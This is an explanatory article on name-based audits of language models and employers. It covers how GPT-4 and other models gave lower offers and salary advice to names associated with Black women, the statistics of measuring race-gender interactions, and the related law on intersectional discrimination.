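# Racial and gender disadvantage toward names in language model decisions, and how Black women fare

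## How name audits work and why Black women are examined as a group

A name audit tests for discrimination by giving a decision-maker the same case several times, changing only the name of the person concerned, and comparing the decisions. Social scientists have long run these tests on employers. Since about 2023, researchers have also run them on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want to know whether a model's advice changes with the race and sex that a name suggests, and whether Black women fare differently than one would expect from the separate results for Black people and for women.

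Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how much to offer someone selling a bicycle. In the barest version of the request, they gave the seller's name but no details of the bicycle, and told the model to reply with only a number. GPT-4's average opening offer was $226 for sellers with white men's names, such as Hunter Becker, $86 for Black men's names, $81 for white women's names and $61 for Black women's names, such as Tamika Washington. A low offer disadvantages the seller, so Black women fared worst, with an average offer about a quarter of that for white men.

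"Black women's names" is shorthand for names that most survey respondents associate with Black women, or that belong mostly to Black women in official records. A person with such a name may not be a Black woman. Salinas and colleagues took ten first names for each of the four groups from a survey of how Americans perceive names, and added the surname Washington or Becker. They used names partly because GPT-4 often refuses to answer when a prompt states a person's race. Researchers disagree about whether names signal only race and sex, or also class and age.

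### Why one answer is not enough

Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict text by assigning a probability to each word or fragment of a word that might come next. The prompt is the text a user supplies, together with any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The model extends the prompt one fragment at a time, normally choosing each at random but favoring the more probable ones. The same question can therefore produce a different answer on a second try.

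A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If a fragment has the raw score *z* and the temperature is *T*, the fragment's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and "yes" has a 60% chance at a temperature of 1, that chance rises to about 69% at 0.5. At zero, the program always takes the most likely fragment, so the answer is always "yes".

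A single offer of $61 for a bicycle could therefore be due to chance, and auditors deal with this in two ways. Salinas and colleagues left the model at its default settings and sent each prompt 100 times for each name, so each group average in the bicycle case is based on 1,000 answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, set the temperature to zero. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should go forward to a phone interview. One answer per candidate was then enough, and they built their sample by varying the cases. They used about 6,000 real job postings with four pairs of profiles for each, and the two profiles in a pair were identical except for the name.

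Setting the temperature to zero makes a result easy to reproduce, but it hides any change in probability that leaves the most likely answer the same. If a name lowers the chance of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the answer is still "yes", whereas a drop from 51% to 49% changes it to "no". An auditor using this method needs many different cases, so that some are close enough to 50% for a small effect to change the answer. Auditors also use several names per group, because a thousand runs with one name give a precise average for that name but no evidence about any other.

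Training on raw text alone produces a base model, which continues whatever passage it receives and may answer a question with more questions. Developers then apply post-training, which some papers call alignment. In this stage, the model learns from examples and ratings of good answers to follow instructions and keep to certain norms. Nearly all models the public uses have gone through post-training, so an audit of a chatbot measures the combined effect of both stages and cannot, by itself, show which stage caused a gap.

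### Audits of employers

Researchers were using audits to study discrimination long before language models existed. From the civil rights era onward, they sent pairs of trained testers, one Black and one white, to apply for the same job or flat. These audits were imperfect because two people never match in every respect an employer might notice. The testers also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally act in ways that produced the result they expected. Training each pair was expensive, so samples stayed small.

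In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers written applications from invented people. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in the Sunday newspapers of Boston and Chicago, covering sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They chose names that were much more common among one race than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the names that people did not link to the expected race. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a Black name to one résumé of each kind. They then waited for employers to call voice mailboxes set up for the study.

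Of 4,870 résumés, those with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. This difference of 3.2 percentage points is the callback gap. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Because names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can explain the gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also gave the results by sex:

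| Résumés | White names called back | Black names called back | Gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, all jobs | 9.89% | 6.63% | 3.26 points |
| Women, administrative jobs | 10.46% | 6.55% | 3.91 points |
| Women, sales jobs | 8.37% | 6.83% | 1.54 points |
| Men, nearly all in sales jobs | 8.87% | 5.83% | 3.04 points |

Black women did worse than white women and white men in this experiment, but slightly better than Black men. The overall rows are not a fair comparison of men and women, because almost all the men's résumés went to sales jobs and most of the women's did not. Within sales, the racial gap among women was half the gap among men and too small to distinguish from chance. But each of the two figures for women in sales is based on only about 500 résumés, which is weak evidence for any claim about how race and sex combine.

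A far larger experiment found the opposite. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They aimed for 125 openings per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per opening, sent in pairs with one Black and one white name. They also randomized the applicants' sex, age and other details. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. That is 9% of the Black contact rate, much smaller than the 50% found in 2004, partly because employers replied to far more of the applications.

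The average gap in contact rates between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, by margins that largely cancelled out. The effect of a woman's name also depended on race. It raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for applicants with white names and lowered it by 0.7 points for applicants with Black names. Each effect is at most marginally significant alone, but the 1.4-point difference between them is significant at the 5% level. Combined with the overall racial gap, this difference implies a penalty for a Black name of roughly 1.3 points among men and 2.8 among women, and Black women heard back least often of the four groups.

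The human baseline is firmer for race than for Black women in particular. Both experiments found that employers preferred white women to equally qualified Black women, but whether Black women also do worse than Black men is less settled. The later experiment deserves more weight on that question because it had about 17 times as many applications and sent men and women to the same jobs, though it covers only entry-level work at very large companies. Because both experiments recorded only first contact, neither could detect discrimination by an employer who calls everyone back and then hires unequally.

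### Race and sex taken together

A researcher who looked only at sex in Kline and colleagues' data would have reported no discrimination, because white women's small advantage offset Black women's small loss. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) had described this kind of error three decades earlier in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She argued that American courts and campaigners treated discrimination as a matter of either race or sex, but not both together. They based their idea of race discrimination on the experience of Black men and their idea of sex discrimination on that of white women, so a Black woman was protected only as far as her experience matched one of theirs. The study of how such categories combine is now called intersectionality.

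Her leading example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over its assembly plant in St. Louis. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. Other women made seats and upholstery there, but none of them was Black. General Motors began hiring Black women for production work in 1970. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 employees were Black women, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 a recession led the company to lay off workers, starting with the most recently hired, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

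The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule continued the effects of the old exclusion. The trial court considered sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination for the rule to perpetuate because General Motors had hired women for years, and did not consider it relevant that these women were white. It wanted the race claim combined with another suit already under way against the company, which would have made the case about Black workers in general. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs could sue for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".

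On appeal, the Eighth Circuit stated that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the trial court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court rulings, it upheld part of the judgment on other grounds and sent the rest back to the trial court. Crenshaw noted that other courts had disagreed with the trial judge, including the Fifth Circuit, which held in 1980 that the law protects Black women as a group. She objected that even these courts treated Black women's claims as a departure from the standard case.

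In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a second case in her article, a Black woman alleged that her employer had passed her over for promotion. The courts would not let her represent all women or all Black workers, so she had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone, and the company had too few of them for any pattern to reach statistical significance. Even if the courts had let her use the wider groups, those statistics could have hidden discrimination against Black women. For example, an employer might receive applications from 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 10 Black women, and hire half of each of the first three groups but none of the Black women. The success rate would be 45% for women and 50% for men, and likewise 45% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. With samples of this size, either difference could easily be luck, so separate tests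 for race and sex would find no significant difference even though the employer had rejected every Black woman who applied.

In an audit, the researcher decides how many Black women apply, so the group can be as large as any other. This avoids the problem of small numbers that defeated Moore's case, provided the researcher reports all four groups and not just the two averages. Splitting the results by race and sex shows whether a Black woman's name brings a worse outcome than the other names do. It does not capture everything Crenshaw meant, because she was writing about how Black women live and how institutions understand them. Salinas and colleagues also caution that such a split is not a full account of intersectionality.

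### Treatment and impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and researchers disagree about which a name audit measures. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that does not mention race or sex but disadvantages one group more than others, without sufficient justification. The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for better jobs. The requirement excluded Black workers disproportionately, and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the work.

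Kline and colleagues argue that their experiment measures disparate treatment. An employer who infers race from a name and acts on that inference has treated the applicant differently because of race, whatever the motive, and courts may infer intent from the difference in treatment. They also found no clear sign that particular first names mattered within each group of the same race and sex, which supports the view that employers read the names mainly as signals of race and sex.

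Salinas and colleagues interpret their own audit of language models more cautiously. They argue that such an audit shows the effect of a name, which is strongly correlated with race but is not race itself. Disparate treatment also requires intent, and it is hard to say what intent would mean for a program. They prefer to treat the gaps they found as evidence that could help show disparate impact, with justification judged separately for each use.

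The disagreement is about how the name affects the decision. If a model lowers its offer because the name suggests a Black woman, the case looks like disparate treatment, even though nobody intended it. If the model lowers it because of something else the name suggests, such as income, the case looks more like disparate impact. A gap in the outputs is consistent with either explanation, and it doesn't settle liability, which depends on who used the model, for what, and under which law.

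A name audit changes only the name, so it can find no gap even when a model discriminates through other parts of the application. A screening model that rejected everyone without a diploma would treat Emily and Lakisha alike on identical résumés, but it would still reproduce the practice that the Supreme Court ruled unlawful in *Griggs*.

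## Advice about a named person: the Stanford audit

In most name audits, a decision-maker accepts or rejects an applicant. Salinas and colleagues at Stanford Law School instead asked language models for advice that ordinary users might want about someone else, such as how much to offer for that person's car or how likely the person is to win an election. Their audit, released in February 2024 and revised in January 2025, is the source of the often repeated finding that Black women's names receive the least advantageous advice. That finding is an average over many questions, and the results vary a good deal from one question to another.

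### Forty-two prompts and forty names

The team wrote five scenarios, each meant to touch a different stereotype:

- **Purchase** (wealth): what to offer the named person for a bicycle, a car or a house.
- **Chess** (intelligence): the named player's probability of beating an opponent called Greg Baker.
- **Public office** (electability): the named candidate's chances in a two-person race in Chicago for city council, mayor or senator.
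- **Sports** (athletic ability): the named newcomer's place among the top 100 new players in basketball, American football, hockey or lacrosse.
- **Hiring** (employability): what starting salary to offer the named person as a security guard, software developer or lawyer.

Each of these 14 variations came in three versions. The first gave the name and almost nothing else. The second added a description, for example that the car was a 2015 Honda Accord. The third also added a numeric anchor, a figure that bears directly on the answer, such as the car's $15,000 valuation in Kelley Blue Book, an American price guide. GPT-4 answered each of the 42 resulting prompt templates 100 times for each of 40 names, producing 168,000 answers.

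Every question asked for a number, because a yes-or-no answer can hide a small effect. An earlier résumé audit of other models had found no bias by race or gender, and Salinas and colleagues suspected that its yes-or-no measure was too coarse to detect any. To get numbers, they told the model to reply with only a figure and to give its best guess. This worked for 99.96% of the answers, but it made the test less like a real conversation, in which a chatbot might ask what sort of bicycle it was. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of advice on choosing a physician, argues that such reluctance to answer may be a merit, because a model that declines to choose between comparable doctors who differ only in name is easier to defend than one that chooses by name.

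In the purchase scenario, the user is buying from the named person, so a low figure helps the user and harms the seller. If the buyer follows the advice, bargaining starts lower and the seller has to push harder to reach the same price. The seller never sees the advice and cannot know that another name would have led to a better offer. The same is true in the hiring scenario, where the user is an employer and the named person is a candidate. The audit measured only the suggested figure, not whether users follow such advice or what price the two sides agree on.

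The audit paired every Black first name with the surname Washington and every white one with Becker, because respondents to the survey behind the names linked no other surnames so strongly to one race. The racial gap therefore also includes the effect of anything else GPT-4 associates with either surname. This does not affect comparisons between men and women of the same race, who share a surname.

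### Where Black women's names came last

The appendix gives an average for each of the four groups in every template. These are some of GPT-4's suggested offers, in dollars:

| Prompt | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | 226 | 86 | 81 | 61 |
| Bicycle, described, with book value | 396 | 394 | 394 | 393 |
| Car, no details | 19,165 | 16,375 | 18,270 | 16,444 |
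| House, no details | 360,700 | 383,590 | 336,275 | 319,690 |
| House, described | 296,336 | 270,735 | 308,720 | 280,685 |
| Lawyer's salary, no details | 82,485 | 83,950 | 79,785 | 79,375 |
| Lawyer's salary, described | 71,715 | 70,085 | 66,960 | 64,370 |
| Lawyer's salary, described, with prior salary | 128,785 | 129,195 | 129,460 | 129,730 |

For the house with no details, GPT-4 suggested the highest offers for Black men and the lowest for Black women, a gap of $63,900. The four groups need separate averages because comparing only the races would have missed this gap and shown a slight advantage for Black names, with about $352,000 for Black sellers and $348,000 for white sellers.

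Salinas and colleagues converted the results, which were in dollars, probabilities and percentages, to a common scale and averaged them for each name. They left out sports, where they had deliberately written prompts likely to favour Black athletes. Black women's names did worst on this combined measure by a wide margin. The pattern held across individual names, so it cannot be due to one or two unusual names.

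Black women's names did worst on the combined measure, but not in every variation. When the prompt gave no details, they had the lowest average in four of the six purchase and hiring variations: the bicycle, the house, the security guard and the lawyer. When the prompt included a description, they were lowest in only two, the software developer and the lawyer, while White women's names were lowest for the bicycle, the car and the security guard, and Black men's for the house. For the car with no details, the average offers for Black men's and Black women's names differed by only $69, which is well within chance.

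Black women's names can come last overall without coming last each time because both racial and gender gaps affect them. When the prompt gave no details about the car, GPT-4 gave lower offers to Black sellers of both sexes. When the prompt described a gifted chess player, it gave women of both races a 79% chance of winning, compared with 85% for men. Black women were at a disadvantage in both cases, Black men only in the first, and white women only in the second. Testing whether Black women do worse than the two gaps combined would predict requires a separate calculation.

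Some results favored Black names. When the prompt gave no details about the person, GPT-4 suggested paying software developers with Black names about $1,300 more than those with white names, and Black women slightly more than white men. Lawyers with Black names also had a small advantage of about $500, but only when the prompt didn't describe them. Security guards with Black names gained about $400 when the prompt gave their age and experience. When the prompt described the chess players, Black men had the highest predicted chance of winning of the four groups.

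Answers about basketball consistently favoured Black athletes. When the prompt described a skilled player, GPT-4 ranked Black names around 16th on average and white names around 22nd, and Black women ranked nearly as high as Black men. Salinas and colleagues had expected this because of stereotypes about Black basketball players. They included lacrosse as a contrast because few of its players are Black, but GPT-4 did not favour white names there. Stereotypes therefore explain the basketball results better than the lacrosse results.

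The paper's abstract describes the biases as consistent across the 42 templates, which is a stronger claim than its tables support. The main chart also makes the results look more uniform than they are, because it shows only the variation with the largest gap for each scenario. In the full tables, GPT-4's advice without a numeric anchor disadvantaged Black women's names on average, but the gaps were large for some questions and absent or reversed for others.

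### Why a number helped more than a description

Salinas and colleagues expected a model to rely on stereotypes most when the prompt gave it little other information. The bicycle results fit this expectation. When the prompt identified the bicycle as a 2021 Trek Verve 3, the difference between white men and Black women fell from $165 to $15. Naming the make and year of the car cut the racial gap from about $2,300 to $24.

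GPT-4 slightly favoured Black sellers until the description of the house included the number of rooms, the size, the year of construction and the city, Austin in Texas. It then suggested about $27,000 more for white sellers than for Black sellers. Some answers explained the higher price by assuming that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. The description didn't specify the part of Austin, so the name could still influence that guess. Similarly, adding that the lawyer was 35 and had three years of experience raised the salary difference between white men and Black women from $3,110 to $7,345.

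A numeric anchor nearly removed the gaps in most scenarios. Chess shows most clearly why. The anchored prompt gave the players' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, as 1800 for the named player and 1600 for the opponent. Elo ratings come with a formula for the expected score of the first player:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((1600 − 1800)/400)) ≈ 0.76

GPT-4's average answer was 0.76 for all four groups. In sports, the anchor stated that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th. GPT-4 answered 45th for every name, because the prompt had in effect supplied the answer.

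Small gaps remained where the figure left more room for judgment. GPT-4 still suggested $146 more to white sellers of the $15,000 car, about 1% of the offer. Mistral Large, which the team also tested, suggested about $6,100 more to white sellers of a house with a listed value of $500,000. For the lawyer, the figure reversed GPT-4's order, and Black women received the highest offer by a few hundred dollars.

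The city council race is the only scenario in which an anchor clearly failed. GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates the same 43% chance of winning, both when the prompt gave no details and when it included a description. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimate rose to 52% for white candidates but only to 45% for Black candidates. It was 45% for both Black women and Black men, and 53% for white women. A likely reason is that the sum is little help in predicting the winner without knowing what the opponent has raised, so it was not an anchor in the same sense as a chess rating or a book value. None of the other five models showed this gap, so it is weak evidence of a general problem, but it does show that including a number in the prompt does not always prevent one.

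Anchors work only if the user has a relevant figure and thinks to include it, and the figure itself can be unfair. Every candidate in the audit had the same prior salary. In practice, a woman whose last employer underpaid her would bring a lower anchor to the next negotiation, and a model that relied on it would carry the underpayment forward even if her name had no effect on its advice.

### The same prompts on other models

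Salinas and colleagues ran the prompts on five more models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-3 70B, Mistral Large, and Google's PaLM-2. The bicycle with no details gave the most uniform result. White men's names received the highest average offer and Black women's names the lowest in all six models, though the size of the difference varied greatly:

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Black women's offer as a share of white men's |
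|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $226 | $86 | $81 | $61 | 27% |
| PaLM-2 | $469 | $336 | $343 | $240 | 51% |
| Llama-3 70B | $446 | $287 | $307 | $262 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | $197 | $155 | $165 | $144 | 73% |
| Mistral Large | $210 | $182 | $169 | $163 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | $366 | $306 | $327 | $301 | 82% |

The bicycle is thus GPT-4's most extreme result and a poor guide to the typical gap. Salinas and colleagues found that the other models were more biased than GPT-4 on the combined measure. When prompts again gave no details, Black women's names also drew the lowest offer in five of the six models for the house and for the lawyer, but in only three for the car. Mistral Large had the widest gap for lawyers, with average offers of about $105,300 for white men and $90,200 for Black women.

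Describing the house widened the gap in favour of white sellers in four of the six models, not only in GPT-4. In Llama-3 70B, the gap grew from about $8,000 to $41,000. It narrowed in Mistral Large and GPT-3.5.

A follow-up experiment suggests why a model can treat the same names so differently from one question to the next. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of Llama-3 and again found that its advice disadvantaged people with Black names. They then switched off the model's internal units that mattered a great deal for prompts with Black names but not for those with white names. The average gap fell almost to zero when they chose the units using the same kind of question that they tested, but by only about 40% when they chose them using financial decisions and tested them on purchases. Part of the cause of the racial gap therefore seems to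 be specific to each kind of decision, so a result for bicycles is limited evidence about salaries. The experiment covered race only and did not report on Black women separately.

### Whether such a gap could be justified

The audit shows that names change the advice, but it does not determine whether the change is wrong or unlawful. Salinas and colleagues accept that some people may find certain gaps justified.

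The paper's example is a model that gives more cautious investment advice to people from racial minorities. Nyarko explains the argument for such a model in *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), an interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The argument is that people with Black names have fewer resources on average, and people with fewer resources should generally take less risk, so users might be more satisfied with advice that takes the name into account. The paper lists stigma and paternalism as harms of this approach. Nyarko's own position is that a company may use names this way only if it deliberately decides to, and that the model should not do so unnoticed.

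The argument is weaker for purchases. Cautious investment advice might benefit the person whose name prompted it, but a low offer for a bicycle benefits only the buyer. Nyarko thinks a model might learn to make such offers from classified advertisements, if Black sellers' cars sell for less because the sellers tend to live in poorer areas. That would explain the lower offers, but a seller with a good car would still have no reason to accept one.

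Besides their caution about intersectionality, Salinas and colleagues warn that an audit like theirs is not a complete test for bias. They recommend it as a routine check before a model is released, partly because it is cheap.

### Later audits of salary advice

Researchers have since concentrated on pay negotiations, where the person affected is often the user. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, built on the Stanford design. In June 2024 they asked four versions of ChatGPT to suggest an opening salary figure for a recent graduate joining Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and wrote each prompt once as the employee and once as the employer. They sent 98,800 prompts to each version.

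When the employee asked, all four versions recommended higher salaries for "he/him" than for "she/her", by about $800 to $1,300, or roughly 1% of the salary. When the employer asked, none showed a significant difference between "he" and "she". Other features of the request mattered far more. For example, GPT-4 Turbo recommended about $22,900 more to employees than to employers for the same job. Geiger and colleagues did not test race.

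The Stanford hiring prompts also used the employer's voice, and GPT-4 suggested $3,600 less for women than for men as lawyers when the prompt gave no details. Geiger and colleagues signalled gender with pronouns instead of names, and their prompts specified the company, the job, the region, the degree and the candidate's experience. Either difference could explain their smaller gap, but neither study can separate the two effects.

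Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, stated the user's sex or ethnicity outright. They asked four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, what salary to request for junior and senior posts in five fields in Denver, and collected 30 answers for each case. The models often recommended lower salaries for women than for men, and for some ethnic groups than for others. Of 400 comparisons between pairs of groups, which also included migrants and refugees, 111 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold.

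The main test gave each user only one trait, so no user was both Black and female. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average figures in one user, a male Asian expatriate, and those with the lowest in another, a female Hispanic refugee. The man received significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests. This shows that disadvantages can accumulate, but the comparison changes sex, ethnicity and migration status together and gives no estimate for Black women.

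The most recent of these audits tested the models closest to current ones. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave candidates for management and consulting jobs the same qualifications and changed only the first name and the matching pronouns. All four models recommended a higher salary target for men. The difference ranged from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 to $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because the models differed so much.

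When asked to rank 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate, the models also placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men. The rankings were in line with the judgments of 500 American adults about which terms suit a traditional caregiver and which suit a breadwinner. Born and colleagues argue that even if the models are accurately predicting what women and men tend to want, applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is a form of discrimination. Their position is stricter than Nyarko's, since he leaves room for a company to knowingly choose to do this.

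Born and colleagues used only names that people associate with white Americans, partly because the Stanford audit had suggested that race might also change the advice. Their results are good evidence that models still disadvantaged women in salary advice in 2026, but they don't show how models treat Black women.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 42 Stanford prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the original audit, GPT-4o, was released in May 2024, and GPT-4's results come from a November 2023 version. Newer models may not show the same racial gaps in advice. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable racial gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran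 of hiring, lending and medical triage, which found no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons. But GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models that recommended lower salary targets to women in Born and colleagues' audit. Because a model can show no gap in one kind of decision and still give unequal advice in another, it is not known how Black women's names fare in current purchase and salary advice.

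## Measuring whether Black women fare worse than race and gender alone predict

The statement that Black women fare worst can mean that their names have the lowest average of the four groups, that their names trail white men's by more than any other group's do, or that their names do worse than the race gap and the gender gap together would predict. Only the third means that race and gender have a combined effect beyond their separate ones.

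Testing each group against white men does not show which group fared worst. An audit might find a significant gap between white men and Black women, and none between white men and Black men, without showing that Black women did worse than Black men. Showing that requires comparing the two groups directly. In the Stanford audit, this comparison shows no real difference for the car with no details.

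### The additive prediction

The interaction is the part of Black women's outcome that the separate race and gender gaps do not predict. Let WM, BM, WW and BW stand for the average outcomes of white men's, Black men's, white women's and Black women's names. The prediction starts from white men, adds the difference that a Black name makes among men, and adds the difference that a woman's name makes among white people:

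predicted BW = WM + (BM − WM) + (WW − WM) = BM + WW − WM

The interaction is the observed average minus this prediction:

interaction = BW − BM − WW + WM

If a higher figure is better for the named person, a negative interaction means that Black women do worse than predicted. The interaction equals the race difference among women minus the race difference among men. The 1.4-point difference in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on large employers is such an interaction.

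A ratio version assumes that a Black name changes the outcome by the same percentage for women as for men, instead of by the same amount:

predicted BW = BM × WW / WM

ratio interaction = (BW × WM) / (BM × WW)

Here a value below 1 means that Black women do worse than predicted.

For the bicycle with no details, GPT-4 offered Black women the least of the four groups on average, but still more than the separate race and gender gaps predict. The additive prediction is 86 + 81 − 226 = −$59, which would mean the seller paying the buyer, and the ratio prediction is about $31. The observed average was $61. The race gap and the gender gap each cut the white men's average of $226 by more than 60%, which left little room for the offer to fall further.

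For the lawyer whose age and experience the prompt gave, the additive prediction is 70,085 + 66,960 − 71,715 = $65,330. The observed average was $64,370, which is $960 lower. Salinas and colleagues give a 95% interval for each of the four averages, with half-widths between $468 and $572. Squaring the half-widths, adding them and taking the square root gives a margin of about $1,060 for the interaction. Its interval therefore runs from a shortfall of about $2,020 to a surplus of about $100, which includes zero. The ratio version gives a shortfall of 1.6% with a margin of 1.5%, which narrowly excludes zero. Because the result depends on which of two reasonable formulas is used, it is weak evidence of an interaction.

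The same calculation for the six purchase and hiring prompts with no details gives a mixed picture:

| Prompt, no details | Additive prediction for Black women | Observed | Interaction | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | −$59 | $61 | +$120 | ±$13 |
| Car | $15,480 | $16,444 | +$964 | ±$550 |
| House | $359,165 | $319,690 | −$39,475 | ±$17,740 |
| Security guard | $29,096 | $28,275 | −$821 | ±$250 |
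| Software developer | $75,520 | $75,240 | −$280 | ±$670 |
| Lawyer | $81,250 | $79,375 | −$1,875 | ±$930 |

Black women's names did worse than predicted for the house, the guard and the lawyer, and better than predicted for the bicycle and the car. The ratio version gives the same direction in all six cases. In the three cases where Black women's names did worse, Black men's names drew average offers at least as high as white men's, while Black women's names drew lower average offers than white women's. Because there was no race penalty among men in these cases, the shortfalls do not come from adding separate race and gender penalties.

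### Why "worse than each alone" is not enough

Some audits use a weaker criterion and report an intersectional effect whenever a group such as Black women fares worse than either race alone or gender alone would predict. Separate race and gender penalties are enough to meet this criterion, even if they don't interact. If a Black name costs a seller $5 and a woman's name costs $3, simple addition predicts that a Black woman loses $8, which is more than either penalty alone.

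Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often the criterion flags subgroups when no interaction exists. They built 150 artificial datasets from three models' answers about invented people, keeping the separate effect of each identity but removing every interaction. The criterion still flagged an average of 66 out of 738 subgroups, and at least one in every dataset. Much of this error came from the significance test usually used with the criterion, which shuffles the identity labels at random. Shuffling simulates identity having no effect, so an ordinary race or gender gap is enough to produce a significant result.

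Their alternative fits a regression in which each identity has its own effect and none interact, then measures how far each subgroup lies from its fitted value. It estimates what chance alone would produce by keeping the fitted values and randomly flipping the signs of the leftover differences 2,000 times. This method falsely flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset. When the researchers added interactions of known size, it found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the weaker criterion with the same repaired test.

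They then applied both methods to 13 open models' answers about 10,000 invented Indian people. The weaker criterion flagged 7.1% of subgroups and the additive method flagged 3.0%, with little overlap between the subgroups flagged. The prompts stated caste, religion, gender identity and other traits outright, so these rates do not apply to Black women's names, although the flaw in the criterion still does.

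### Putting different outcomes on one scale

Audits report gaps in dollars, rating points or callback rates. To compare these gaps, researchers usually divide each one by the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes vary. For the lawyer described in the prompt, GPT-4 offered white names $2,110 more than Black names on average. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly $8,500 within each group, so the gap is about 0.25 standard deviations.

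For a yes-or-no outcome with an overall rate *p*, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). About 8% of the résumés in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment received a callback, which gives a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Their callback gap of 3.2 points in favour of white names is therefore about 0.12 standard deviations.

This does not make GPT-4 twice as biased as those employers. The employers' decisions vary because of different jobs, different résumés and luck, while GPT-4's offers vary mostly because the same question is asked repeatedly. Lowering the sampling temperature would usually reduce that variation and make the standardized gap larger, even if the gap in dollars stayed the same. Reporting both the raw and standardized gaps is safer, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit covering hiring, lending and medical triage, does for a rating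 gap of 0.047 points, or 0.04 standard deviations.

The scale also affects whether an interaction appears. Suppose an employer calls back 40% of white men, 20% of Black men, 20% of white women and 10% of Black women. Subtracting the race and gender gaps of 20 percentage points each from the white men's rate predicts 0% for Black women, so they do 10 points better than predicted. Using ratios instead, halving the white men's rate once for race and once for gender predicts 10%, which matches Black women's actual rate. Rounding can also create interactions. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to a four- or five-point scale, even their own method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, against a target of 5%.

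### Names and prompts are samples too

The margins in the table treat the answers behind each group average as independent, but those answers come from only ten names, and answers about the same name may be similar.

Statisticians call this clustering. With *m* answers per name, and a share *ρ* of the variation lying between names instead of within them, the variance of a group average grows by a factor of about

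1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

As an illustration, if names accounted for just 5% of the variation in the Stanford answers, this factor would be almost 6 and every margin would be about 2.4 times as wide. The interactions for the bicycle and the security guard would still be distinguishable from zero, but those for the car, the house and the lawyer would not. A large number of answers can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

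*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) collected 300,000 responses in which six models filled a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. The models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence. Among the names' traits, gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and then race. An audit that uses one prompt therefore measures bias only for that prompt, and an audit that uses a few names may mistake an effect of age or popularity for an effect of race.

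The remedy is to use many names and prompts, and to calculate uncertainty from the variation among them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, calculates its uncertainty intervals by resampling whole matched sets of cases. It also divides the spread among six group averages by the spread that repeated runs would produce by chance. Some correction of this kind is necessary because six averages will always differ a little, even if the model ignores names. Leaving out one name at a time also shows whether a single name drives the result.

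### Many tests and small effects

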